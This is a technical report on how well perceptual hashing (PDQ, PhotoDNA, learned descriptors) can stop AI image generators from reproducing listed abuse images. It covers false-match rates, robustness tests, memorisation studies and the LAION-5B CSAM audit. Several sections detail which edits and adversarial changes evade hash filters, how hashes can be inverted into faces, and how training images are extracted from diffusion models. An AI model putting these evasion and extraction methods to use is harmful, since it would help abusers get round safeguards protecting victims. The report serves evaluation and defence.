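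NCMEC or the IWF could settle much of this, because they have access to both the pictures and the hashes. Comparing the IWF's roughly three million image hashes with each other would involve nearly five trillion pairs. Staff would have the unpleasant work of separating false matches from the many slightly different versions of the same picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to CSAM to help with an evaluation, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper.

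### Error rates that companies report

Companies' own figures show much lower error rates. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) reports that in 2024 the company acted on about 1.5 million images and videos that its matching software had flagged as CSAM. They came from private Messenger and Instagram conversations that included a user in the EU. Users appealed against the decisions on 76,900 of them, and Meta restored about 1,800. That gives an error rate of 0.12% for all the items it acted on, down from 0.32% in 2023.

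Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider Meta's figure consistent with their estimates. However, Meta divides its errors by the number of items flagged, while they divide theirs by the number of pictures in the collection, so one percentage can't be used to confirm the other. Calculating a comparable rate would require the number of pictures Meta scanned, which Meta doesn't report.

Appeals are also an imperfect way to find errors. Users contested only about 5% of the flagged items, and Meta reversed its decision on 2.3% of those. Someone falsely accused of sharing CSAM has an obvious reason to appeal, so the uncontested 95% probably contain proportionally fewer mistakes, but they probably still contain some. But some of the 1,800 reversals may have been due to a wrong entry on the list rather than a false match.

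Google's figures are more informative because reviewers looked at the flagged images. According to the European Commission, reviewers could not confirm 18 of 1,576 hash matches as CSAM in 2023 (1.14%) and 10 of 1,834 in 2024 (0.54%). The samples are small, but reviewers confirmed about 99% of the matches, which could not happen if the system constantly confused innocent pictures with listed ones.

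Microsoft told the Commission that it had too little data to calculate an error rate. It reversed its initial decisions on 34 items, but the Commission's report doesn't give the reasons.

An image generator's operator might not do as well as Meta, because a check of the generator's outputs would probably find far fewer real copies than the 1.5 million items Meta found in one year.

### A hypothetical day at an image generator

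Suppose a generator produces ten million pictures a day, and its operator compares them with two million PhotoDNA hashes, about as many as StopNCII's list holds, and 100 of the pictures are copies of listed images. These numbers are hypothetical. The calculation also assumes that the outputs and the listed images resemble each other as much as the celebrity portraits do, and that the software misses copies as often as it missed similar pictures in Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's test.

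Ten million pictures and two million hashes make 20 trillion comparisons a day. At a threshold of 150, the number of false matches is

20,000,000,000,000 / 2³⁴·² ≈ 1,000

The software would find 76 of the 100 copies. Of the roughly 1,090 pictures it flagged, 7% would be copies. At a looser threshold of 175, it would find 82 copies but also produce about 32,000 false matches, so only 0.25% of its flags would be correct.

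The estimate of 1,000 false matches at the stricter threshold is very uncertain because it rests on a single event. The confidence range runs from about 25 to 5,700, so the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 75% to 1%. The estimate for the looser threshold is more stable, at roughly 23,000 to 46,000 false matches, but even 23,000 would be too many if a person had to review each one.

The assumption of 100 copies may be too high. Microsoft identified 0.00027% of the items it processed in 2023 and 2024 as CSAM, or about one in 370,000. At that rate, ten million pictures would include 27 copies, and the share of correct flags at a threshold of 150 would fall from 7% to 2%. Microsoft's figure also covers content that people already had, whereas a generator has to recreate a listed picture before its output can match.

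The assumption about portraits is probably too pessimistic for most services. Applying the same calculation to the 11.7 billion items that Microsoft processed in 2023, with a list of one million hashes, gives nearly 600,000 false matches. Microsoft identified about 32,000 items as CSAM worldwide that year, so it would have discarded around 18 false matches for every correct one, while Google's reviewers discarded about one match in a hundred. The companies may use stricter thresholds or different software, but the simplest explanation is that the pictures people send and store are much more varied than celebrity headshots. A generator that people use for landscapes and logos should have far fewer than 1,000 false matches a day, though one that specialises in portraits might not.

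### PDQ and a second check

StopNCII uses hashes from both PDQ and PhotoDNA, and the example may overstate or understate false matches for PDQ. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that earlier studies observed similar but less severe limitations in PDQ, but none of the tests described here counted its false matches among portraits or nudes.

McKeown and Buchanan's comparison of 50 million pairs of Flickr photographs is too small to show whether false matches are rare enough for this use. Even if it had produced no matches, it could have ruled out only false-match rates above about one in 17 million pairs. At that rate, a list of two million hashes would falsely match about 12% of the generator's pictures.

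A large enough test is feasible. To show that PDQ would cause fewer than 100 false matches a day in the example, researchers would need about 600 billion comparisons without a false match, which they could get by comparing 1.1 million different portraits with each other. Since PDQ's code is public, they wouldn't need Meta's help. Generated portraits would be better still, because both PhotoDNA studies used ordinary photographs, and pictures from the same model may resemble each other more than photographs by different people do.

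StopNCII accepts only intimate images, so in the meantime the operator could use a nudity classifier, a model that judges whether a picture shows nudity, to confirm each hash match. The classifier should clear a clothed portrait or a mountain that falsely matches a hash.

How much this helps depends on the share of false matches that the classifier also flags. As a rough guide to a good classifier's performance, the European Commission cites a false-positive rate of 0.1% for one made by Thorn, which develops child-safety software, though that classifier looks for CSAM rather than nudity in general. Suppose the operator's classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the false matches and recognises 95% of the true copies. At a threshold of 150, about one false match and 72 copies a day would remain, so 99% of the flags would be correct. At a threshold of 175, there would be 32 false matches and 78 copies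 a day, and 71% of the flags would be correct.

Those results assume that the false matches are as easy to classify as ordinary pictures, which may not be true. Everything on StopNCII's list should be intimate, and a picture is more likely to match a nude by accident if it has a similar pose and pattern of light and dark, as another nude might. On a generator that allows adult content, many of the false matches could therefore show nudity, and the classifier would correctly flag them.

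If half of the false matches were nudes, about 500 would remain at a threshold of 150, and only 12% of the flags would be correct. At 175, about 16,000 would remain, and 0.5% of the flags would be correct. The second check therefore works best on a generator that rarely produces nudity. But an operator that bans nudity altogether could block nude images with the classifier alone.

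## Laboratory tests of altered copies

At a given threshold, perceptual hash matching usually detects copies that have been compressed or resized, but it is much less reliable for copies that have been cropped, rotated, mirrored or given a border.

### Seven alterations of 250,000 photographs

McKeown and Buchanan chose 250,000 of their million Flickr photographs at random, made seven altered copies of each, and measured how far each copy's hash was from the original's. They tested six algorithms but not PhotoDNA, because Microsoft restricts access to it. Two of the six, ColourHash and Wavehash, were useless for large collections because thousands of photographs shared a single hash. The table shows the average share of bits that changed in three of the others.

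| Alteration | PDQ | pHash | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Enlargement to 150% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Small thumbnail | 7.2% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Watermark in one corner | 10.3% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| 5% cropped from each edge | 32.6% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| Black border | 39.5% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| Mirroring | 49.8% | 49.0% | 28.2% |
| *Unrelated photographs* | 50.0% | 49.0% | 49.7% |

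PDQ's recommended threshold is 31 bits, or 12% of the hash. Compressed and enlarged copies usually fall well within it, as do most thumbnails. Watermarked copies have a median distance of 24 bits, but the spread of distances suggests that PDQ would miss perhaps a third of them. It would miss nearly all the cropped, bordered and mirrored copies.

Such a small crop changes many of PDQ's bits because PDQ stretches every picture to the same square, which moves objects near the edges of the cropped picture outwards by up to 5% of its width. The finest wave patterns that PDQ records change from light to dark about every 6% of the width, so a shift of 5% can almost reverse them. The 64-bit pHash records only patterns about twice as broad, which probably explains why the crop changes a smaller share of its bits.

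Loosening PDQ's threshold to about 84 bits would catch half of the cropped copies, but with a list of two million hashes it would also match at least 4% of innocent pictures, because even ideal hashes of unrelated pictures come that close about once in 50 million comparisons. Cropping changes only about 6 of NeuralHash's 96 bits, but a 6-bit threshold would also match the closest pair of supposedly unrelated photographs, which differed in only 5 bits. Accepting only identical hashes would miss about 99% of the cropped copies.

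Borders also make the hashes of unrelated pictures more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to different photographs, the average distance between the pHashes fell from 49% to 43%. A list with many images in the same website's frame could therefore produce extra false matches with other framed pictures.

### PHASER and the size of a test

*PHASER* (McKeown, Aaby and Steyven, 2024) presents an open-source framework for running such tests. The user chooses a hash algorithm, an alteration and a distance measure. The software compares originals with their altered copies and with a similar number of unrelated pictures.

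In a small demonstration with red borders, PDQ cleanly separated the distances for copies from those for unrelated pictures, while the two overlapped partly for pHash and heavily for ColorHash. This is compatible with PDQ's poor result for borders in the table. Under PDQ, bordered copies differ from their originals in about 101 bits and unrelated pictures differ in about 128, so a threshold of 115 would sort most pairs correctly. But with a list of millions of hashes, practically every picture would match at least one hash at that threshold.

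McKeown and colleagues also examined how many photographs a test needs. They repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and looked for the threshold at which the rates of false matches and missed copies were equal. For shrunken copies hashed with PDQ, this threshold ranged from 17% to 41% of the bits in samples of 1,000 photographs and from 32% to 39% in samples of 10,000, and it varied even less in samples of 100,000. A small sample probably contains too few unusual pictures, which leaves a wide gap between copies and unrelated pairs, and any threshold within that gap looks perfect.

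The framework also revealed an odd pattern in mirrored pictures: every second bit of a pHash tended to stay the same, while the bits in between tended to flip. The formula for PDQ's coefficients, which are similar to pHash's, explains why. Mirroring replaces column x with column 63 − x, and

cos(πu(2(63 − x) + 1)/128) = (−1)ᵘ · cos(πu(2x + 1)/128)

Coefficients with an even u stay the same, and those with an odd u change sign. Because the median is usually close to zero, changing the sign usually flips the bit. About half of the bits therefore differ, as they would for an unrelated picture, but here it is predictable which bits will flip.

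McKeown and colleagues used this pattern to give more weight to the reliable bits, which cut PDQ's average equal error rate across six alterations from 9.0% to 4.7%. Most of the gain came from mirrored copies. However, relying on fewer bits presumably makes accidental matches on a large list more likely, and their test was not designed to measure this.

### PhotoDNA, rotation and a 2026 benchmark

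Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 1,000 photographs in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. Compression changed more than 10% of the bits in 3% of PhotoDNA hashes and in no PDQ or NeuralHash hashes. Rotation by a random angle changed more than 10% of the bits in every hash from all three algorithms. A filter that darkens the corners did so in at least 88% of hashes. The sample was small by PHASER's standard, but the size matters little when nearly every picture gives the same result.

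Madden and colleagues' result for resizing is more doubtful. In their test, resizing changed more than 10% of the bits in 99% of PhotoDNA hashes, whereas Steinebach matched about 99% of compressed or resized copies. The results probably differ because Madden and colleagues counted differing bits, although PhotoDNA hashes consist of numbers. If one of these numbers rises from 127 to 128, all eight of its bits flip, but the L2 distance barely changes.

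Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) made a broader comparison in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They applied 35 alterations to 2,000 product photographs and searched for the originals among 98,985 registered images. They set each method's threshold so that about one in ten million comparisons with an unregistered picture would produce a false match.

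| Method | Stored bits | Altered copies found |
|---|---|---|
| DINOHash | 96 | 23.7% |
| pHash, short version | 64 | 37.3% |
| pHash, long version | 256 | 49.2% |
| PDQ | 256 | 49.5% |
| PDQ, with mirrored and rotated versions | 256 | 54.6% |
| DINOv2, small version | 12,288 | 61.2% |
| SSCD | 16,384 | 71.2% |
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | 8,192 | 75.5% |

The percentages depend heavily on which alterations the researchers chose, so they are less useful than the ranking and can't be used to predict how many copies a generator would miss. The false-match rate is also too high for a large list. With two million hashes, it would produce about one false match for every five pictures. At a tenth of that rate, SSCD still found 69.7% of the copies and DINOv2 found 57.1%.

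When the researchers pasted a picture at half size onto another photograph, or placed it in a screenshot template, none of the perceptual hashes ranked the original first. The best learned method did so for 58% of the pasted pictures and 18% of the screenshots. The poor results on screenshots are a serious weakness because people often share pictures that way.

### Designs that tolerate more alterations

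A longer hash mainly helps distinguish unrelated pictures. The 64-bit pHash has few possible thresholds, and Kazempourradi and colleagues found none strict enough for a false-match rate of one in 100 million. The 256-bit version allows a more suitable threshold, so it finds more copies. But the extra bits describe finer patterns, which are more sensitive to cropping, and longer hashes leak more information about the picture.

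Hashing several versions of each image works well for mirroring and quarter turns, because there are only eight combinations. PDQ can derive all eight hashes from one set of coefficients, so this adds very little computation. At a fixed threshold, it could produce up to eight times as many false matches. But even after Kazempourradi and colleagues adjusted the threshold to compensate, using all eight hashes raised the share of copies PDQ detected from 49.5% to 54.6%. Developers who use PDQ in an image generator therefore have little reason not to hash all eight versions.

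Crops are harder to handle because an image can be cropped in any number of ways. If StopNCII stored hashes of 20 versions of each image, its two million hashes would become 40 million and false matches would increase about twentyfold. The submitter's phone would also have to compute all 20 hashes for each image.

Learned image descriptors tolerate crops much better than PDQ does. A neural network converts each picture into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and copy detectors such as SSCD are trained to give similar numbers for altered copies of the same picture. When Kazempourradi and colleagues kept only the central 70% of each side, SSCD still ranked the original first for 98% of pictures, and PDQ for none. But SSCD stores 64 times as many bits as PDQ, and its developers trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial use. It also wrongly matched 0.7% of *different* photographs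 of a registered product, an error PDQ almost never made. If SSCD were used with a StopNCII list, that kind of error could block a photograph a woman had chosen to publish, because the photograph resembled one she had reported.

Computation is unlikely to be an obstacle, because DINOv2 took about two milliseconds per picture on a graphics processor, far less than it takes to generate the picture.

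A learned method is not necessarily better. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) reports that DINOHash survives alterations much better than NeuralHash, but its developers calculated the false-match rate with a formula because the rate was too low to measure. When Kazempourradi and colleagues set a threshold using real pictures, a 96-bit hash also called DINOHash found fewer than half as many copies as PDQ.

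Operators can also combine algorithms. *MONET* used pHash to remove near-identical pictures and then SSCD to find flips, large crops, colour changes and added watermarks. If a match with either algorithm is enough, the operator finds more copies but also gets the false matches of both. Requiring both to match produces fewer false matches but misses more copies. In either case, the list needs two hashes for every image.

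### Deliberate evasion and forged matches

Someone might also alter a picture specifically to defeat the software. Kazempourradi and colleagues needed only barely visible changes to evade all the learned descriptors they attacked, and somewhat larger ones to evade PDQ. They could often make the two trained copy detectors they tested match an unrelated picture to a listed one, but they could rarely do this with PDQ. The descriptors that best tolerate ordinary edits may therefore make it easier to get an innocent picture blocked.

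Madden and colleagues were more reassuring in 2024, reporting that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash were notably robust. None of their attempts to forge a match succeeded. They assumed that the evader couldn't inspect the algorithm, had a limited number of tries and had to keep the picture looking good. They criticise earlier studies for ignoring such limits.

Those limits are reasonable for a casual user, but Madden and colleagues also defined success strictly. They counted an evasion only if at least 30% of the hash changed, although PDQ stops matching at about 12%. When they counted changes of 10%, evasion of PDQ succeeded far more often. PhotoDNA was easy to evade without an added defence, even under the 30% requirement. The assumption that the algorithm is secret is also weaker now, since PDQ's code is public and Deryck and colleagues have published a mathematical description of PhotoDNA.

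*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across eight learned hashes, evasion succeeded 98.6% of the time when the evader had full knowledge of the system and 20.6% when the evader had no access to the model's internals. The paper's defence reduced these rates to 11.8% and 1.3%, respectively.

However, the defence requires someone to alter the original slightly before publication, which a victim can't do to a photograph that somebody else already has. The other half of the defence, which repeats the comparison many times with slightly different versions, still let through 43.8% of evasion attempts by fully informed attackers. The full defence also made SSCD miss 23.6% of ordinary altered copies, up from 0.5%. A variant of PDQ with mathematically guaranteed robustness resisted every attack under the defence, but only because it also matched every pair of unrelated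 pictures.

### What a hash reveals about the photograph

StopNCII and Take It Down depend on people believing that a hash doesn't expose their photograph. NCMEC told users of Take It Down that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues dispute this in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024). They trained a generative model on 1,000 celebrity portraits and their hashes, which could then produce approximate faces from new PDQ, PhotoDNA or NeuralHash hashes. Many of the faces had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape. Hawkes and colleagues conclude that companies should guard hashes almost as carefully as the photographs themselves. They wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 but had received no reply when they published.

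When Hawkes and colleagues hashed the faces reconstructed from PDQ, the new hashes matched the originals on an average of 54.8% of their bits, compared with 61.3% for PhotoDNA. The PDQ result is less alarming than the reconstructed faces make it look, because the hashes of unrelated pictures also match on about half of their bits. Hawkes and colleagues nevertheless interpret even 50% as recovering half of the image's features.

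Madden and colleagues also reconstructed faces from PhotoDNA hashes but couldn't recognise the people. With a more varied collection of pictures, they recovered nothing meaningful. The two studies disagree partly about what counts as revealing a picture. A PDQ hash contains only 32 bytes, so most of the detail in a reconstructed face must come from what the model learned about faces in general. The result may be a plausible face with roughly the right layout but the wrong identity.

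Kazempourradi and colleagues measured identification directly by reconstructing product photographs and using each reconstruction to search for its original among 5,000 candidates. The search found the original for 0.2% of reconstructions from PDQ, ten times the rate expected by chance, and for 1.7% of those from DINOv2. None of these studies used intimate images, so it is unclear how much a hash would reveal about a body or a pose. The risk from a single PDQ hash is probably small, but it would grow if lists used richer descriptors that tolerate cropping.

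Anyone who has the list and a copy of a photograph can hash the photograph and check whether it is listed, which is simpler than reconstructing an image from its hash. An abusive former partner who worked at a company with access, or who obtained a stolen list, could learn that a woman had reported a particular picture. Sharing the list with hundreds of AI companies would make this more likely. Unlike a leaked password, the hash of an existing photograph can't be changed.

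Both proposed ways of altering the hashes have drawbacks. Madden and colleagues suggest flipping some bits at random, which makes reconstruction harder. But flipping 10% of a PDQ hash would use up about 26 of the 31 differing bits the threshold allows, so the software would miss many more altered copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues scrambled DINOv2 descriptors with a secret key, and without the key their reconstructions did no better than chance. But scrambling also reduced the share of altered copies found from 61.2% to 51.9%. Every company that computed its own hashes would also need the key, so scrambling would protect the list only from outsiders.

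Hawkes and colleagues instead propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. They hadn't found an existing version that suited such a service and planned to develop one. The method they outline also relies on identical hashes, but McKeown and Buchanan found that only 23% of compressed copies and 2% of enlarged ones kept the same PDQ hash. A practical version would therefore also need to find near-matches privately.

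For now, Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit an image only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect someone to upload it soon. Following this advice would expose fewer hashes, but it would also give a generator fewer images to check against.

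## Experiments on whether generators reproduce listed images

The earlier example assumed that a generator produced 100 copies of listed images in a day. Such copies can come from memorisation or from light edits of uploaded images. Researchers have studied memorisation in detail but have done much less work on how AI edits affect hashes.

### Copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen in 2023

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model trained on 160 million images. They picked the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in the training data, used their captions as prompts and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all.

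To find the copies, they first compared the 500 pictures for each caption with each other. Because each run starts from new random noise, these normally differ, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorised image. They then compared the suspects with the training images, using the distance

d(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are corresponding pixel values between 0 and 1, and n is how many values there are. They counted a distance of up to 0.15 as a copy. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02.

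By this rule the model had copied 94 training images, and manual inspection raised the total to 109. That is about one for every 3,200 captions, even though the captions belonged to the images most likely to be reproduced. In 58% of the copied images, the main subject was a recognisable person.

Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The search started from duplicated images, so it couldn't measure how often the model copies other images, but a separate test of 10,000 unusual images found no copies. Google's Imagen model copied more often, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and 3 of 500 unusual images that each appeared only once. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Imagen's larger size and longer training on fewer images. Some of the gap on duplicated images may also exist because the Imagen test covered only the 1,000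 most duplicated.

The risk for abuse lists is therefore mainly that generators will reproduce pictures that had spread widely before a developer collected the training data. A photograph that a woman hashed with StopNCII before anyone posted it can't have been in a web collection. CSAM that has circulated for decades is more likely to be reproduced, unless the developer removes it before training.

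Duplicates don't explain all the copying. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had removed many duplicates from the training data. About 1.2% of the pictures had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image, which the researchers treated as a possible copy. They searched only about 40% of the training images, so they may have missed some copies. But SSCD can give a high score when just one object is copied, and some high-scoring pictures just had simple textures. A perceptual hash would match far fewer of these pictures.

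Somepalli and colleagues also found that a very specific caption can lead a model to reproduce the image it was paired with, and that a model copied less when duplicates of an image had different captions. A leaked nude would presumably be easier to reproduce if dozens of websites posted it under the same title, with the woman's name in it, than if each site described it differently.

### Newer models and less exact copies

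Even prompts known to trigger memorised images seldom produce exact copies. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) generated one picture from each of 1,826 such prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model mostly reproduced layouts rather than pixels. Only 39 pictures (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and they came from 5 training images.

The share of pictures that would match a hash list may differ from 2.1%, because PDQ ignores fine detail and might match some of the layout copies too. None of the memorisation studies described here hashed its copies with PDQ or PhotoDNA, though a future study could do so with little extra work.

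*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) traced much of the exact copying to how version 1.4 pads short prompts. The model's text encoder always processes 77 tokens (units of text) and fills out a shorter prompt by repeating an end marker. Each repetition carries nearly the same summary of the whole prompt, so the model gives that summary too much weight. When Kim and No replaced the filler with exclamation marks and masked the real end marker, the copying largely stopped and the pictures remained good.

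Exact copying largely disappears in version 2.1, which uses different filler. But its developers had also removed duplicates, so comparing the two versions can't separate the two causes. The experiment on version 1.4 is better evidence that the filler matters. It also means that results from version 1.4, which most memorisation studies use, may not generalise well to models with other text encoders.

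Kim and No noted in May 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, a newer open model, for memorisation. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) does describe a small test. The researchers started with 108 ordinary product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirt", and added short descriptions such as "abstract art". On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43 of the phrases reproduced at least one image template, a shop photograph in which only the printed design changed. Some templates showed real models whose photographs the researchers could find online. They then tried successful phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. All three still showed some memorisation, but less than the older models, and the templates often came back only in part or with changes.

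Webster (2023) had already extracted largely intact training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney 4 in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*. But Yarkoni and colleagues also found pictures that combined several sources, including one with a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. If a model did this with a listed nude, an acquaintance might recognise the woman by her tattoo, but the hash would almost certainly not match.

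Autoregressive generators, which predict an image piece by piece much as a language model predicts text, may memorise more. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, recovered 698 training images from one such model with only 5,000 attempts, and 36 and 5 from two others, but they had to give the model part of each target image. An abuser who can do that already has part of the image, so this is a much less direct route to a listed image than typing a prompt.

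None of these experiments covers the image generators that OpenAI and Google offered in 2026. A large model with a cleaned training set probably produces exact copies rarely, but nobody has measured the rate for the services that would run an output check.

### Models trained on a handful of pictures

Copying is much more common when a model learns from few images. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models from scratch on different numbers of 32-by-32-pixel images and generated 500 images with each model.

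| Training images | Copies among 500 generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 and 394 in two runs |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 and 6 in two runs |
| 1,000, with three times as much training | 24 |
| 2,000 or more | 0 |

The exact numbers won't carry over to a large model that someone fine-tunes, because its earlier training already covered a wide range of pictures. But fine-tuned models also carry the risk. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a method for recovering training pictures from fine-tuned models that people share online.

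An offender who fine-tunes a model on a few dozen listed images could therefore get near-copies of them. A company that offers fine-tuning can check images against the list when customers upload them, which is more reliable than waiting for the model to generate a recognisable copy.

### Five cases

The table gives the likely result of each check in five situations, assuming the operator uses PDQ at the recommended threshold and the user hasn't cropped or otherwise disguised an uploaded picture.

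| What the generator produces | Upload check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised listed image | No match, because there is no upload | Possible match |
| A light edit of an uploaded listed image | Match | Probable match |
| A heavy edit of an uploaded listed image | Match | Probably no match |
| A new fake nude from a clothed photo | No match | No match |
| A second deepfake from the same photo, after someone listed the first | Usually no match | Usually no match |

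Memorisation is the one case in which only an output check can help, and even then the check may miss an accurate copy. Carlini and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion was trained on random square crops of non-square images. If the model memorises such a crop of an upright photograph, its output will be missing some of the top, the bottom or both. PDQ is poor at matching cropped images, so it would probably miss this copy.

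For edits of an uploaded image, a rough calculation shows how much a model can redraw before PDQ stops matching. Each coefficient in the hash depends on the whole picture, so a change in one area affects all of them a little. Let f be the share of the picture that the model redraws, and r the correlation between the old and new brightness patterns in that area, from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for identical ones. If contrast is spread evenly over the picture and the coefficients roughly follow a bell curve, then

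share of bits that change ≈ arccos(1 − f(1 − r)) / π

With unrelated new content (r = 0), redrawing 5% of the picture changes about 26 of the hash's 256 bits, 10% changes 37, 20% changes 52 and half changes 85. The threshold for a match is 31 bits, so swapping a small face in a full-length nude would usually leave a match, but replacing the whole background would not.

In *Robust Hashing Meets Inpainting*, Steinebach and Yannikos (2025) used AI to redraw parts of pictures, then tested PhotoDNA and three other hashes, but not PDQ. Pictures could still match after large changes to what they showed, although simple cropping disrupted matching. Steinebach and Yannikos consider it a weakness that pictures with different meanings can match. For a generator's operator, it is partly an advantage, because an abusive picture with a new face or a changed object may still match the original.

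The upload check should normally stop both kinds of edit before the output check runs. An output check gives the operator a second chance to catch them, but it can fail for the same reason as the upload check. If a user crops a listed photograph before uploading it, the edited picture will usually have the same crop, and both checks will miss it. The output check is unlikely to catch a heavy edit, so the operator should put its effort into the upload check.

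Neither check can detect a fake nude made from a clothed photo. SWGfL's *Responding to AI misuse and “Undressing” Images on Social Media* describes people using AI to undress others in publicly available photos. StopNCII doesn't list such photos, the fake is new, and hashes of other nudes of the same person don't match it. When Carlini and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a clearly recognisable picture that wasn't close to any training image. SWGfL's *The Law and Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Images (‘Deepfakes’)* explains that a text prompt or a face swap can also produce a new picture of a real person. A face swap can match only if the body comes from a listed picture and the model keeps most of it.

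### Why a second deepfake is usually a new image

Suppose the woman finds the fake, saves a copy and adds its hash to StopNCII's list. The man then gives the same tool the same clothed photo and instructions. The tool draws new random noise, and the model removes it in steps that each depend on the previous one. Small differences at the start can therefore lead to a different arm position, different shadows or a different body outline. The noise also helps determine thousands of pixel values that the instructions don't specify, so two pictures that fit the same instructions can have very different hashes.

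There is little reason to expect a match with a listed image if the generator made the whole picture from text. An edited photo is less clear-cut, because the new fake and the listed one may share the same face, pose and room. *EditTrack* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that an editing model gives similar results when it receives the same photo with a similar instruction, and confirmed this on 50 edited pictures with six measures of similarity, including pHash. A different model gave less similar results.

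However, images that count as similar in that experiment aren't necessarily close enough to match on a list of millions. If the tool redraws 40% of the photo and the two new bodies have closely related brightness patterns (r = 0.8), the rough formula gives a difference of about 33 bits between the hashes, just over the threshold. The difference is about 52 bits at r = 0.5 and about 76 if the patterns are unrelated. A second fake from the same tool may therefore match occasionally, especially if the redrawn area is small. The operator can't rely on this, because the man can change the instructions, use another tool or generate more pictures until one gets through.

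Jiang and colleagues didn't test nudification tools, and their pictures included artworks as well as photographs. Researchers could easily run a better test without any abusive material by changing the clothes in a few thousand ordinary photographs, repeating each edit with new noise, and counting how many pairs fall within PDQ's threshold.

A listed fake might also match the clothed photo it was made from, if the tool changed only a small part of it. An upload check would then happen to block the man's next attempt with that photo. But on a social network, the same match could block the woman's own profile picture, and a reviewer would have to recognise that it wasn't the reported image.

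The woman could list every version she finds, but this quickly becomes hard work because she can submit at most 20 files at a time and has to open a new case to add more, according to StopNCII's *FAQ*. The man can make new versions faster than she can find them. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* warns that people can use generative AI to make modified or new variants that evade existing databases.

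### Whether StopNCII covers deepfakes

Public statements seem to conflict on whether StopNCII works against AI-generated deepfakes. In September 2025, The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images*, a Bloomberg report, reported that StopNCII can't block AI-generated deepfakes in advance. It quoted David Wright, chief executive of SWGfL, as saying of synthetic or entirely different images that "the hash is not going to trap it". A year later, in a statement that Ofcom published, Wright described StopNCII as a tool for fingerprinting intimate images, "including AI-generated deepfakes".

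Both statements are correct because they concern different hashes. The hash of a real photograph won't match a new fake, but once the fake exists, its own hash can match copies of it. SWGfL says hashing works for both real and AI-generated images if the person has access to the content.

A screenshot is enough if the victim can't get the original file. The *FAQ* asks people to remove any border around it without cropping the picture itself, which is sensible because PDQ is bad at matching images that have been bordered or cropped.

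Wright's 2026 statement also describes blocking an image "before it is ever shared". For a deepfake, that is possible if a blackmailer sends it to the victim and she hashes it before he posts it. If she learns of it only after it is online, the hash can stop only later uploads.

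## Audits of training data against hash lists

The best-documented check of a training set took place after developers had trained models on it. The set, LAION-5B, parts of which developers used to train Stable Diffusion, is a list of about 5.8 billion web addresses of images, with captions and a few automatic scores, including an estimate of how likely each image is to be sexual or otherwise unsafe for work. LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled the list from a public crawl of the web. Anyone training a model had to download the images from the original sites.

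In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for CSAM on behalf of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services. The search found many hundreds of known images and new ones that were not on any list.

### How Stanford searched 5.8 billion links

In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel about the method. Microsoft offers PhotoDNA as an online service that fetches an image from a web address and compares it with hashes of known CSAM, so Thiel's team never had to download or view the images. But Thiel recalled a default limit of five queries a second, and at that rate checking every link would have taken about 37 years.

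The team therefore began with the images most likely to be abusive, judging by their captions and unsafe scores, and sent those to PhotoDNA. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may legally view such material, and they checked which matches were correct.

The team then ran a nearest-neighbour search from each confirmed image. LAION's data came with a numerical description of what each image shows, and the search found the images with the most similar descriptions. These were usually different pictures on a similar theme, and the team checked them with PhotoDNA too.

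MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the numbers for one segment of the dataset. PhotoDNA first found 27 matches, whose neighbours included 2,773 further candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and 88 of them matched. That is about one in 22, compared with about one image in 5.8 million confirmed by the audit across the whole dataset. Only 43 of the 88 were distinct images, and some appeared up to eight times.

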